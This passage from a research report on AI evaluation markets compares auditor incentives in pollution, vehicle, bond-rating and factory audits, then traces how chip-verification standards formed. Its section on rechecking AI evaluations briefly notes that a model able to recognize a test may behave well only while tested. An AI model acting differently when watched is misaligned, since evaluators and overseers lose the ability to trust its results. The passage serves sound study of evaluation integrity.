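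Paying auditors helps less in Bova's model when the market has only about 10 AI companies, which is closer to the situation in frontier AI. Having only about 10 auditors does not change the results. The model also matches companies with auditors, so a company cannot reject a good auditor and choose a bad one. Bova expects that companies in a free market would probably pay more to auditors likely to judge them favorably, but the model does not include this pressure. It therefore supports paying auditors whom the developer didn't choose, rather than competition among auditors paid by developers.

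Bova also warns that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty. If people trust auditors mainly because they have exposed unsafe companies, an auditor whose clients behave well will seem to have achieved nothing. That auditor might exaggerate small faults to get noticed. A better measure of reputation would be how rarely later evidence contradicts an auditor's reports.

### A simulated evaluator that sells extra attempts

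The simulation of the AI market by Dave and colleagues includes a separate case with a captured evaluator, meaning one that depends on income from the developers it evaluates. The evaluator is a company that charges developers 0.05 units of research money for each submission and publishes only the best score. Developers that pay also see new tests early, which moves their estimate of what a test rewards 70% of the way toward the truth.

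Dave and colleagues simulated a case in which six developers compete over 40 monthly rounds. Two developers with rich parent companies each get an allowance of 2 units for submissions, while two others get nothing. The researchers ran the case 30 times with developers following fixed rules and twice with language models planning the strategy. In the language-model runs, a developer could submit up to 10 versions per round. Each run had a matching run without the paid submissions.

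The two methods give opposite results for market power. Dave and colleagues measure it with an index that runs from near 0, for many small companies, to 1, for a monopoly. Paid submissions raised the index by an average of 0.041 in the fixed-rule runs and lowered it by an average of 0.029 in the two language-model runs. The increase could easily be chance, since a difference at least that large would turn up about 20% of the time without any real effect. Two runs are too few to establish the decrease. The case therefore doesn't show whether selling extra attempts helps large developers to dominate.

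In both language-model runs, paid submissions widened the gap between published scores and how well the systems met customers' needs, by 0.010 on average. One developer, Apex, gained about 8 percentage points of market share while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by about 2 points. Dave and colleagues attribute its success to making good use of the extra submissions rather than to being safer.

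Picking the best score would be expected to widen the gap by arithmetic alone, so the wider gap adds little independent evidence. Dave and colleagues approximate the inflation from *N* attempts as the typical error multiplied by √(2 ln *N*). For 10 attempts this is about 2.1 typical errors, but the exact figure for bell-curve errors is about 1.5, so the formula overestimates the inflation when *N* is small. They also chose the strength of early access so that its effect would stand out from random variation, and removed the usual delay before results appear. Those choices are sensible for exploring what might happen, but not for estimating the size of the effects.

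More importantly for competition between vendors, the simulation has only one evaluator. It leaves out conflict-of-interest disclosure, rival evaluators that weight the same qualities differently, and the effect of an evaluator's record on whether people trust it. A developer therefore cannot threaten to go elsewhere, and an evaluator cannot win business by being stricter. The case models an evaluator that sells favorable conditions rather than a race to the bottom among competitors.

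### What nobody has measured for AI

Hiding the other results never makes a false pass less likely, so that conclusion holds whatever the correlation between errors. Most of the other predictions depend on quantities that nobody has measured for AI evaluators:

| Unmeasured quantity | What depends on it | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readers who take a pass at face value | Whether adding honest evaluators makes the market work less well | Show buyers the same report with and without a warning about hidden results |
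| Correlation between evaluators' errors | How much shopping pays, and how much full disclosure helps | Give several evaluators the same systems with planted faults |
| Chance that someone proves a report was lenient | Whether reputation deters false passes | Review the original evaluation after every serious incident |
| Extra cost of a good audit, and how many more faults it finds | How much a government must pay auditors under Bova's scheme | Compare auditors' costs with the planted faults they catch |
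| Share of missed faults that a government would discover | Whether taking back payments punishes bad auditors | Plant faults in audited systems and see which ones government testers find |

The rank correlations between public benchmarks do not fill the second row, because they don't show which faults each test missed.

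## Field and natural experiments on testers paid by the tested

Nobody has measured how often AI evaluators wrongly pass a system because its developer pays them, but researchers have looked for similar effects in older industries. One team ran an experiment on pollution auditors in India, and others used records of vehicle inspections, bond ratings and factory audits to compare testers with different numbers of rivals or different people paying them. The Indian experiment provides the strongest evidence because a lottery decided which factories used the new audit system. In the other studies, the groups may differ in ways the records don't show.

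### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases. The report goes to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the rules, auditors need recertification every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

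Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that many of the audit reports were false. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The easiest way for auditors to charge so little was to skip some measurements.

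The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers and the board changed the auditors' contract in four ways.

They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick an auditor known to be lenient or replace one who reported bad news. They also paid the auditors from a central fund, so a plant could not make payment depend on the result. The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the average cost of the work plus a small profit.

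Engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. College staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's, divided it by the normal spread of readings, and combined the results into one score. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

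Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot) in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has a good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

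Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new contract cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and the auditors' particulate readings still bunched below the limit, though much less than before.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new contract. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement.

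About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. Accurate audits probably had the most effect on these plants because the board was more likely to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

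### Why the Gujarat experiment cannot show which change worked

All the plants in the new system got the same four changes. No group had random assignment without the central fund, or rechecks without the higher fee, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. Testing every combination would have split the sample into 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged the sample too small to test even the four changes separately.

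The changes also depend on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, they would have kept hiring those known for leniency, even with rechecks. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price would not have had enough money to take the samples.

When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the number of audit firms working in the new system also rose that year, from 18 to 27. Rechecks may also have had an effect on their own, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a college had recently rechecked one of their clients.

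The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a different contract can make auditors more honest, but weak evidence that changing only who pays would do so. It also started from unusually bad conditions and lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might begin colluding with auditors if the system ran longer.

Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. Plants still pay for their audits, but software now assigns the auditors at random and the price is fixed, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research organization whose affiliates ran the experiment. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since 2015.

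### Vehicle inspectors in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't attract customers with cheaper tests, but they can by passing cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that fails a car can therefore lose repair business worth far more than the test.

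Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a competitor that close, an increase of about 2% over the roughly two million failures in the data.

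A difference between older and newer cars suggests that some of these extra passes were fraudulent. The test reads a car's computer, and a mechanic can erase the fault codes beforehand. Erasing them also resets the computer's self-checks, which take a good deal of driving to complete. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could be tested with two self-checks incomplete, but newer cars with only one, so the older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Neighborhood differences unrelated to fraud would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

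Competition also affected new stations about four times as much as established ones. With no competitor nearby, new stations were a little stricter than established ones. They seem to have become lenient when they had to win customers from competitors. Luxury cars, whose owners switched stations less often, were no more likely to pass where there was more competition.

The data include 442 stations that appeared to test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments, universities and electric utilities. These stations had no customers to lose, yet their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each additional station nearby. If competition were the only thing that differed between crowded and isolated areas, the change should have been close to zero. Vehicle fleets in crowded areas may therefore differ in some way that the records don't capture. Bennett and colleagues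 acknowledge that their results do not definitively prove cause and effect.

The stations that tested their own vehicles also had a pass rate about 4 points below that of similar public stations when neither had a competitor nearby. These stations are the study's closest parallel to a company that buys an AI evaluation tool to find faults in its own systems. They may fail more vehicles because an organization that has to keep its vehicles running wants to know what is wrong with them. But police cars and utility vans may also get harder use than family cars with the same mileage.

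Bennett and colleagues infer leniency from patterns in the pass rates, because nobody retested the cars in New York. They cite earlier estimates, from studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York, that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Those tests were easier to manipulate, but the size of the estimates suggests that removing one nearby competitor would leave most of the leniency in place. A garage with no rival within 0.2 miles still has a reason to please its customers, because they can drive to one further away.

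Some leniency falls short of outright fraud. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder describe inspectors who test a borderline car repeatedly until it appears to pass. An AI evaluator who reruns a test and reports only the best score does much the same.

### Bond ratings after a third agency grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of company bonds, but then Fitch, a smaller agency, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in one part of the transport industry it rose only from 12% to 15%.

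In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. As Fitch gained share in an industry, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings there. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, which suggests the ratings contained less information about risk.

S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would fail to repay their debts. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

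Fitch might simply have grown fastest in industries where risk was hard to judge. Becker and Milbourn checked for this and found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak. They also predicted Fitch's growth from its position in 1995, so later events could not affect the prediction. These checks make other explanations less likely, but they are not a substitute for random assignment.

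Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but found no relation between that share and the level of ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for lasting differences between industries, so the dispute is about whether those controls were enough.

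Results for government bonds are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* used ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself appeared to rate fairly leniently to win business. The study also found that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings. Together, these studies make it hard to predict how one more AI evaluator would affect existing evaluators' standards.

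### Bond ratings before and after the payer changed

A change at S&P offers a more direct test of whether it matters who pays. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, but S&P kept charging investors until 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while different parties paid them.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy would probably have affected both agencies' ratings, so the comparison with Moody's makes that a less likely explanation for the rise.

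S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. In those cases, the agency has more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or the issuer has more to gain from a better rating. This pattern suggests that S&P became too generous. The rise alone would not prove that, because S&P's earlier ratings could have been too harsh, but a correction of harsh ratings would have no obvious reason to depend on fees.

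Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. This makes it less likely that the 1974 result was peculiar to S&P.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings in response. But he argues that critics are wrong to expect accurate ratings just because issuers no longer choose or pay the agencies. The Gujarat reforms went further by also checking auditors' work and paying them more for accuracy.

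### Factory auditors in global supply chains

Large clothing and electronics brands often buy from factories they don't own. Many brands set a code of conduct covering matters such as working hours and safety, and auditors visit the factories to check whether they comply. Either the brand or the factory may pay for the audit.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

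No second team inspected the same factories independently, so the study can't show how many violations the auditors missed. Factories that pay for their own audits might also be better run. But the other results suggest money is only one influence on a tester. An AI evaluator who refuses all payment could still become lenient after working with the same developer for years, or overlook a fault through lack of training. Replacing evaluators regularly would help prevent that leniency, but new ones would have to learn how the developer's systems work.

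### Markets where accuracy earned a reward

Even under Gujarat's old system, a few auditors were accurate. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used the colleges' measurements to assess 17 of the 45 audit firms. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the colleges found, the worst by 1.5 standard deviations, although chance could explain the difference for eight of the fifteen. The other two were about right.

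More accurate auditors seemed to earn more. Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 12% more per audit than those at the 25th, but with only 17 auditors, this difference could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that plants with accurate auditors received fewer costly penalties. The same difference in accuracy was associated with 22% fewer of these penalties, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for how much pollution the board had found in its own earlier inspections.

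Duflo and colleagues suggest that relatively clean plants hired respected auditors to show the board that they were clean. This is how competition is supposed to work in the hopeful view. It required the board to recognize good auditors, which its head said it could do. But the accurate firms had only a small niche and did not drive out the others. Dirty plants had good reason to keep hiring lenient auditors.

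In vehicle inspection, a garage's reputation can help its customers while harming the public. Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied inspections in California and found, as Bennett and colleagues report, that customers were more likely to return to a garage that had previously passed their car. This loyalty discourages garages from inventing faults to sell unnecessary repairs, but it also rewards them for ignoring real faults, because the owner is happy to pass and the exhaust pollutes the air other people breathe.

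John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in a book sold to the investors who relied on them. Anyone could buy it, and no law required investors to use it. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings changed bond yields and reduced the gap between what different investors knew. A private business can therefore sell useful judgments without help from a regulator. But Moody's could rate bonds without the issuer's permission, while an AI evaluator often needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

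### How the studies compare

The table compares the five main studies by whether anyone could recheck the result, who controlled the tester, and who suffered from a false pass.

| Study | Could anyone recheck the true state? | Who chose or paid the tester? | Who suffered from a false pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, pollution | Yes, colleges repeated the measurements | The plant under the old system; random assignment and a central fund under the new one | People exposed to the pollution |
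| Bennett and colleagues, vehicles | Not in this study, which infers leniency from pass rates | The car owner | People breathing the exhaust |
| Becker and Milbourn, ratings and competition | Partly, by waiting to see who defaulted | The bond issuer | Investors |
| Jiang and colleagues, ratings and payment | Only by comparison with Moody's ratings | Investors before 1974, issuers afterward | Investors |
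| Short and colleagues, factories | No | The supplier or the buyer paid | Factory workers, and buyers who wanted the truth |

The evidence that payment affects testers is more consistent than the evidence on competition. In both the S&P and supply-chain studies, testers were more favorable when the tested party paid, and Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when plants no longer chose them or controlled their fees. In New York, testers were more lenient where there was more competition, but the studies of bond ratings disagree. Adding evaluators to a market where developers pay for testing therefore seems an unreliable way to make testing stricter, and perhaps a harmful one. How much of this applies to AI depends on the same three points.

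### Rechecking an AI evaluation

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 AI audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating one audit in five as a check would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost. Frontier developers could easily pay that, but a small company testing a customer-service agent would need a much cheaper version.

An AI model is in one way easier to recheck than a factory, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day, while a developer can save the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested. With that version, the same harness and the original records, a second evaluator could check whether the first had invented results or skipped tests. Unlike the colleges in Gujarat, however, the second evaluator might need the developer's permission for access.

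The colleges could treat their measurements as close to the truth because everyone agreed on how to measure pollution. If two AI evaluators used the same faulty judge, an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would reward them for sharing its errors. It would be better to pay the bonus for finding deliberately planted faults.

Surprise would also help less in testing AI models. Plants in Gujarat knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, but they didn't know when the colleges would come. A model that can recognize a test may behave well even when the test is unannounced.

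The disputed pass mark is a bigger obstacle. The legal limit for particulate matter in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, so an auditor could be lenient only by reporting a false number. An AI evaluator can report every number truthfully and still be lenient by choosing easy test items, a weak attack or a generous pass mark. A recheck that follows the same instructions would miss this leniency. For rechecks to measure it, someone independent of the developer would first have to set the test and the pass mark.

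If many evaluators adopted the same pass mark, researchers could check whether scores bunched just on the passing side, without repeating any tests. Bunching would suggest that evaluators or developers were adjusting something to get a pass. It would not prove dishonesty, because developers might improve a model until it barely passed and then stop. In Gujarat, the colleges' measurements ruled out that innocent explanation.

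### Choosing an AI evaluator

Random assignment works best when testers are interchangeable. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 certified firms took the same kinds of samples. Frontier AI has only a few outside evaluators, and they specialize. A lottery that sent biologists to test a model's hacking skills would produce poor tests, and one held among two or three hacking specialists would be fairly predictable. An independent body could instead choose the evaluator, which would still stop developers from shopping around. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complicated fields, where getting to know a client takes time.

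Evaluators of ordinary business AI are more like New York's garages. There are more of them, many are young companies in need of customers, and clients can switch between them easily. The New York results give some reason to worry that a newcomer in this part of the market might offer an easy certificate to attract its first clients. Unlike the garages, AI evaluators can compete on price. That would give honest newcomers another way to win business, but in Gujarat, where auditors set their own prices, competition pushed the price below the cost of a proper audit.

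### Who suffers from a false pass in AI

These studies mostly concern tests meant mainly to satisfy someone other than the party being tested, so they apply much better to attestations than to tools that engineers buy to find bugs.

The attestation most like the tests in the pollution and exhaust studies is one for a model that could help a criminal attack a hospital, because the patients, like the people breathing the exhaust, would have no say in choosing the tester.

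## How verification tools for chips and software became standardized

Chip designers, unlike the people harmed by car exhaust, choose their own testing tools and pay for the faults those tools miss. Software companies can fix errors after release, but most errors in a finished chip are permanent. The designer has to correct the design and pay a factory to make the chip again, which the industry calls a respin. Chip companies therefore have a strong reason to want tools that find faults. Between about 1990 and 2017, the rival companies that supply these tools came to share the languages and much of the software that engineers use to write tests.

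### What chip-verification tools do

Engineers describe a chip in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language but describes many things happening at once, as they do in a circuit. A simulator runs this description on an ordinary computer, so engineers can see how the chip would behave before anyone makes it.

Suppose two parts of a chip share one memory, and a small circuit called an arbiter controls which may use it. Engineers write a testbench, a program that sends the arbiter requests in random order and checks its responses. They also write properties, statements that must always be true. For example, the arbiter must never let both parts use the memory at once, and it must respond to every request within four ticks of the chip's clock. The simulator reports an error whenever the circuit violates one of these properties. Engineers call properties checked this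 way assertions.

If two parts of a chip never try to access the same memory at the same moment during a simulation, an error-free result doesn't show that the chip can handle that situation. Coverage tools record which situations have occurred, so engineers can see what they haven't tested yet.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, or by finding an input that breaks it. Simulation can't test every input even for some simple circuits. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. But proofs become much harder as circuits grow, so engineers usually prove some properties and rely on simulation for the rest.

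Electronic Design's *Open Verification Methodology Relieves Inefficiencies* (2007), an article by a supplier of ready-made tests, put verification at 60% to 70% of a chip's development schedule. Even so, a trade article from early 2010, reposted as *Accellera believes that the release of its UVM document...* (2011), reported that respins due to design errors had increased because chip complexity was growing faster than the tools were improving.

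### How Verilog became an open standard

Gateway Design Automation, an American start-up, began selling Verilog in 1985. The product was a hardware description language and the simulator that ran it. Cadence, a larger maker of chip-design software, bought Gateway in 1989, so engineers who had written their designs in Verilog depended on Cadence.

Verilog users had an alternative in VHDL, a language that no single company owned. According to Digilent's *Verilog HDL Background and History*, Cadence, which owned Verilog, expected users to move to VHDL if Verilog stayed closed. In 1991 Cadence handed Verilog to a new independent body, Open Verilog International. The IEEE, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, adopted Verilog in 1995.

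Cadence gave up control of Verilog and soon faced more competition for its simulator. *Verilog Resources*, a website for Verilog users, says that small companies began building rival simulators once the independent body existed. Cadence says on its own blog that the three largest suppliers all sell Verilog simulators today because of the decision to open the language.

In return, Cadence kept a product in a market that grew enormously. *Verilog HDL and Its Ancestors and Descendants* (McLellan, 2021) quotes a history by Peter Flake, Phil Moorby and others who helped create the language. They estimate that about 80% of the world's chip-design teams used Verilog or its successor in 2018. Buyers could change simulators without rewriting their designs.

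However, a shared language did not guarantee identical results. In *The Essence of Verilog*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a precise mathematical model of how Verilog should behave. It let them detect bugs in real simulators and ambiguities in the written standard, almost three decades after the IEEE first adopted a Verilog standard.

### The rival languages e and Vera

By the late 1990s, chips had become so large that engineers wanted better ways to write tests than Verilog offered. McLellan describes a new round of "language wars." Verisity sold a test language named e, and Systems Science had another, Vera, which later belonged to Synopsys, Cadence's main rival. A start-up called Co-Design Automation extended Verilog into a language called Superlog. Others wanted to use C++ or Java.

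A chip company that wrote thousands of tests in e could not simply run them in a tool built for Vera. Synopsys tried to ease concern about this by letting anyone use a version of Vera called OpenVera for free, though it kept control of the main copy. Intel backed the effort. According to *Intel/Synopsys pushing Assertion Language*, an April 2002 trade report, Synopsys argued that an open project run by one company was a surer route to a standard than a broad committee.

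Synopsys had in mind a committee of Accellera, an industry body whose members include chip companies and toolmakers. Accellera's chairman, Dennis Brophy, replied that more companies would adopt a standard if more of them had helped write it.

### How IBM's Sugar became PSL

Several of the languages for stating properties came from chip companies, which had developed them for their own engineers: Sugar from IBM, CBV from Motorola and ForSpec from Intel. A company that invents such a language must also write the tools that read it, or persuade a supplier to. When Intel offered ForSpec to the industry in November 2001, it said a standard language would let engineers reuse designs and connect tools more quickly.

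An Accellera committee chose Sugar over ForSpec in April 2002. Greg Spirakis of Intel told the trade press that ForSpec had lost because it came from the wrong faction, and a Synopsys executive called the decision "politicking." Brophy said that the committee had followed its published requirements and that no candidate met all of them.

Synopsys and Intel continued to promote their own language after Accellera chose IBM's Sugar. *Accellera Settles On IBM's Sugar For A Formal Property Language* (Maliniak, 2002) reported that three small toolmakers were supporting both, so for a time the standardization effort left suppliers with two languages to maintain.

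IBM gave up exclusive control of its Sugar language. More than 40 people from over 20 companies helped turn it into the Property Specification Language (PSL), according to Globes' *Accellera EDA standards organization approves IBM's PSL 1.01 as official standard*. In exchange, IBM could expect outside suppliers to build tools for a language close to the one its engineers already knew. Engineers also wanted to write each property once and use it for both simulation and proof. Accellera (2004) announced that it had aligned PSL with the assertions in SystemVerilog, another standard it was developing, and was sending PSL to the IEEE.

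### How SystemVerilog absorbed its rivals

SystemVerilog began with Superlog, which Co-Design had donated to Accellera. In June 2002, only two months after arguing for a standard run by one company, Synopsys gave Accellera four of its own technologies: Vera's features for writing tests, Vera's assertions, a link to programs in C or C++, and a common way for software to read coverage figures. In its announcement, Synopsys (2002) called Accellera the most effective formal standards organization in its industry.

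The same announcement included endorsements from customers. Intel said a single set of assertions would let it use outside suppliers' tools, and Nvidia expected its designers to become more productive. Synopsys gave up control of the donated features, but its rivals now had to build products around features that Synopsys already sold. Synopsys also bought Co-Design that year.

Cadence voted against the next version, SystemVerilog 3.1. In *Cadence Design Systems Negative Ballot Comment on Accellera SystemVerilog 3.1*, Lawrence, Martinolle and colleagues (2003) complained that Accellera had not committed to handing the language to the IEEE's existing Verilog group. In January 2003, Accellera's board had voted six to four, with one abstention, against donating the earlier version immediately.

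Lawrence and colleagues also said that Accellera had rushed the work to announce the standard at a trade conference. Reviewers raised more than 258 issues in two weeks and another 88 in a week, and one engineer, rather than the full committees, sorted through them. Verilog, Superlog and Vera often had different commands for similar jobs, and the draft kept all of these commands.

Cadence had commercial reasons to object. *IEEE forum attendees support SystemVerilog*, a trade report, notes that Cadence was offering the IEEE its own technology, some of which overlapped with SystemVerilog. But duplicate commands are a real defect regardless of Cadence's motives, and they are likely when a committee builds a standard from rivals' products. The IEEE adopted SystemVerilog in 2005, and by then Cadence supported it too. Many of the standard's testing features came from Vera.

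### How rival libraries merged into UVM

Customers were still tied to their suppliers even when their simulators shared a language, SystemVerilog. Engineers build testbenches from a library of ready-made parts, such as one that generates traffic and another that checks the replies, and each supplier's simulator supported a different library. Electronic Design's contributor explained that a test written for one simulator would not run on another as a result. Companies selling ready-made tests had to produce several versions.

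Synopsys had begun developing a library called VMM with the chip designer ARM in 2005. Mentor Graphics, the third large supplier, announced its own library in 2006. Mentor and Cadence then combined their methods, leaving two competing methods instead of three. According to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, their engineers spent a week working out the details. They announced the result, the Open Verification Methodology (OVM), in August 2007 and let anyone use its code.

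Customers pushed OVM and VMM together. In *Accellera at DAC* (2010), Krolikoski, Brophy and Trivedi, who worked for Cadence, Mentor and Synopsys respectively, recount that leading users formed an Accellera committee because many projects bought tests from several suppliers. By July 2009 the committee had 12 recommended practices for using OVM and VMM parts together. These were a workaround, so it next set out to create a single library, the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM).

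The trade article from early 2010 called Intel "the elephant in the room" and credited the agreement to its prodding. It also noted that the suppliers voted at the end of a financial quarter, when customers discuss renewing their licenses. The timing might be a coincidence, but a customer about to sign a large contract can demand changes that a committee of suppliers might otherwise delay for years.

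The committee chose OVM as its starting point in December 2009, then argued over which version to use. Mentor and Cadence had just released a newer one with two features that UVM would need. In *On Committees and Motivations* (2010), a post now on Siemens' website, a Mentor engineer describes being "shouted down" for proposing that version. In April 2010 the committee approved an even later version by a large majority.

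Cadence and Mentor gave up control of OVM, but their customers could move to UVM with relatively little work. Synopsys gave up the chance to make VMM the standard, but UVM included an important part of its technology, a package for testing registers (the small stores inside a chip that hold its settings). According to Siemens' *Accellera VIP-TSC Selects RAL for UVM 1.0 Register Package*, Mentor withdrew a competing design once Synopsys's package could be updated to meet Mentor's needs.

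The IEEE approved UVM as a standard in April 2017. Accellera's *IEEE 1800.2™ for UVM Approved as an IEEE Standard* (2017) says anyone can download it for free. In statements Accellera collected when it sent UVM to the IEEE, the chip company AMD said UVM made tests from outside suppliers affordable and experienced engineers easier to hire, and Nvidia wanted the IEEE's involvement to give UVM stability and a long life.

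### Whether consolidation produced the standards

The three largest suppliers are now Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which bought Mentor. If consolidation had produced the standards, each standard should have followed a fall in the number of suppliers. The dates only partly fit:

| Year | Standards | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | — | Cadence buys Gateway, owner of Verilog |
| 1991 | Cadence hands Verilog to an independent body | — |
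| 1995 | IEEE adopts Verilog | — |
| 2002 | Accellera chooses Sugar and approves the first SystemVerilog | Synopsys buys Co-Design, creator of Superlog |
| 2005 | IEEE adopts SystemVerilog | Cadence buys Verisity, owner of e |
| 2011 | Accellera approves UVM | — |
| 2017 | IEEE adopts UVM | Siemens buys Mentor |
| 2025 | — | Synopsys buys Ansys, a maker of simulation software, for about $35 billion |

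Cadence opened Verilog after buying the company that owned it, but seems to have done so because of competition from VHDL. Opening the language brought new simulator companies into the market, at least for a while. Co-Design donated Superlog before Synopsys bought the company. The takeovers of Mentor and Ansys came too late to explain any of the main agreements.

UVM fits the consolidation theory best. By 2007, three suppliers already provided the main simulators, so only three companies had to agree, which probably made a deal easier. But the same three had been selling incompatible libraries, and customers had to press them to stop. Standards may also have encouraged takeovers, since a newly bought tool is easier to add to a company's range if it reads the same language as the company's other tools. The dates alone can't show whether this happened.

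The market is concentrated today. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (2025) forecast shares of 32% for Cadence, 30% for Synopsys and 13% for Siemens in 2025, or 75% together. Patel's *EDA Market Primer* (2026) puts their combined share above 85%, counting Ansys as part of Synopsys. Both figures cover all chip-design software, so shares of the market for verification tools alone could be quite different.

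Standards have not removed the usual dangers of a concentrated market. In CMA's *Anticipated Acquisition by Synopsys, Inc. of ANSYS, Inc* (2025), the British competition authority found that the deal could raise prices and reduce quality in three types of software, including tools that check how much power a chip will use. It also found that newcomers would need a lot of money, time and expertise to enter the market. American regulators had similar concerns, and the FTC (2025) announced that the two companies would have to sell some assets.

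The CMA was less worried that Synopsys would make its tools incompatible with rivals' tools. Customers choose the software they consider best for each stage of a design, and many would leave a supplier whose products stopped working with the others. This gives even a very large supplier a reason to support common formats. The AI tool companies that larger firms bought in 2026 will face the same pressure only if their customers also combine tools from several suppliers.

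### What became common and what each chip company still decides

Chip companies and their suppliers agreed on far more about how to write a test than about how much testing to do:

| Layer | What the industry shares | What each chip company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting terms | A common way for software to read coverage figures | Which situations to count |
| Test software | Verilog, SystemVerilog, PSL and the UVM library | Which supplier's simulator to buy |
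| Test content | Ready-made tests for widely used connections such as USB | Tests for the parts of the chip it designed itself |
| Pass marks | None in these standards | How much coverage is enough, and which properties need proof |
| Qualifications | Widespread experience with UVM | Whom to hire and how to check their work |

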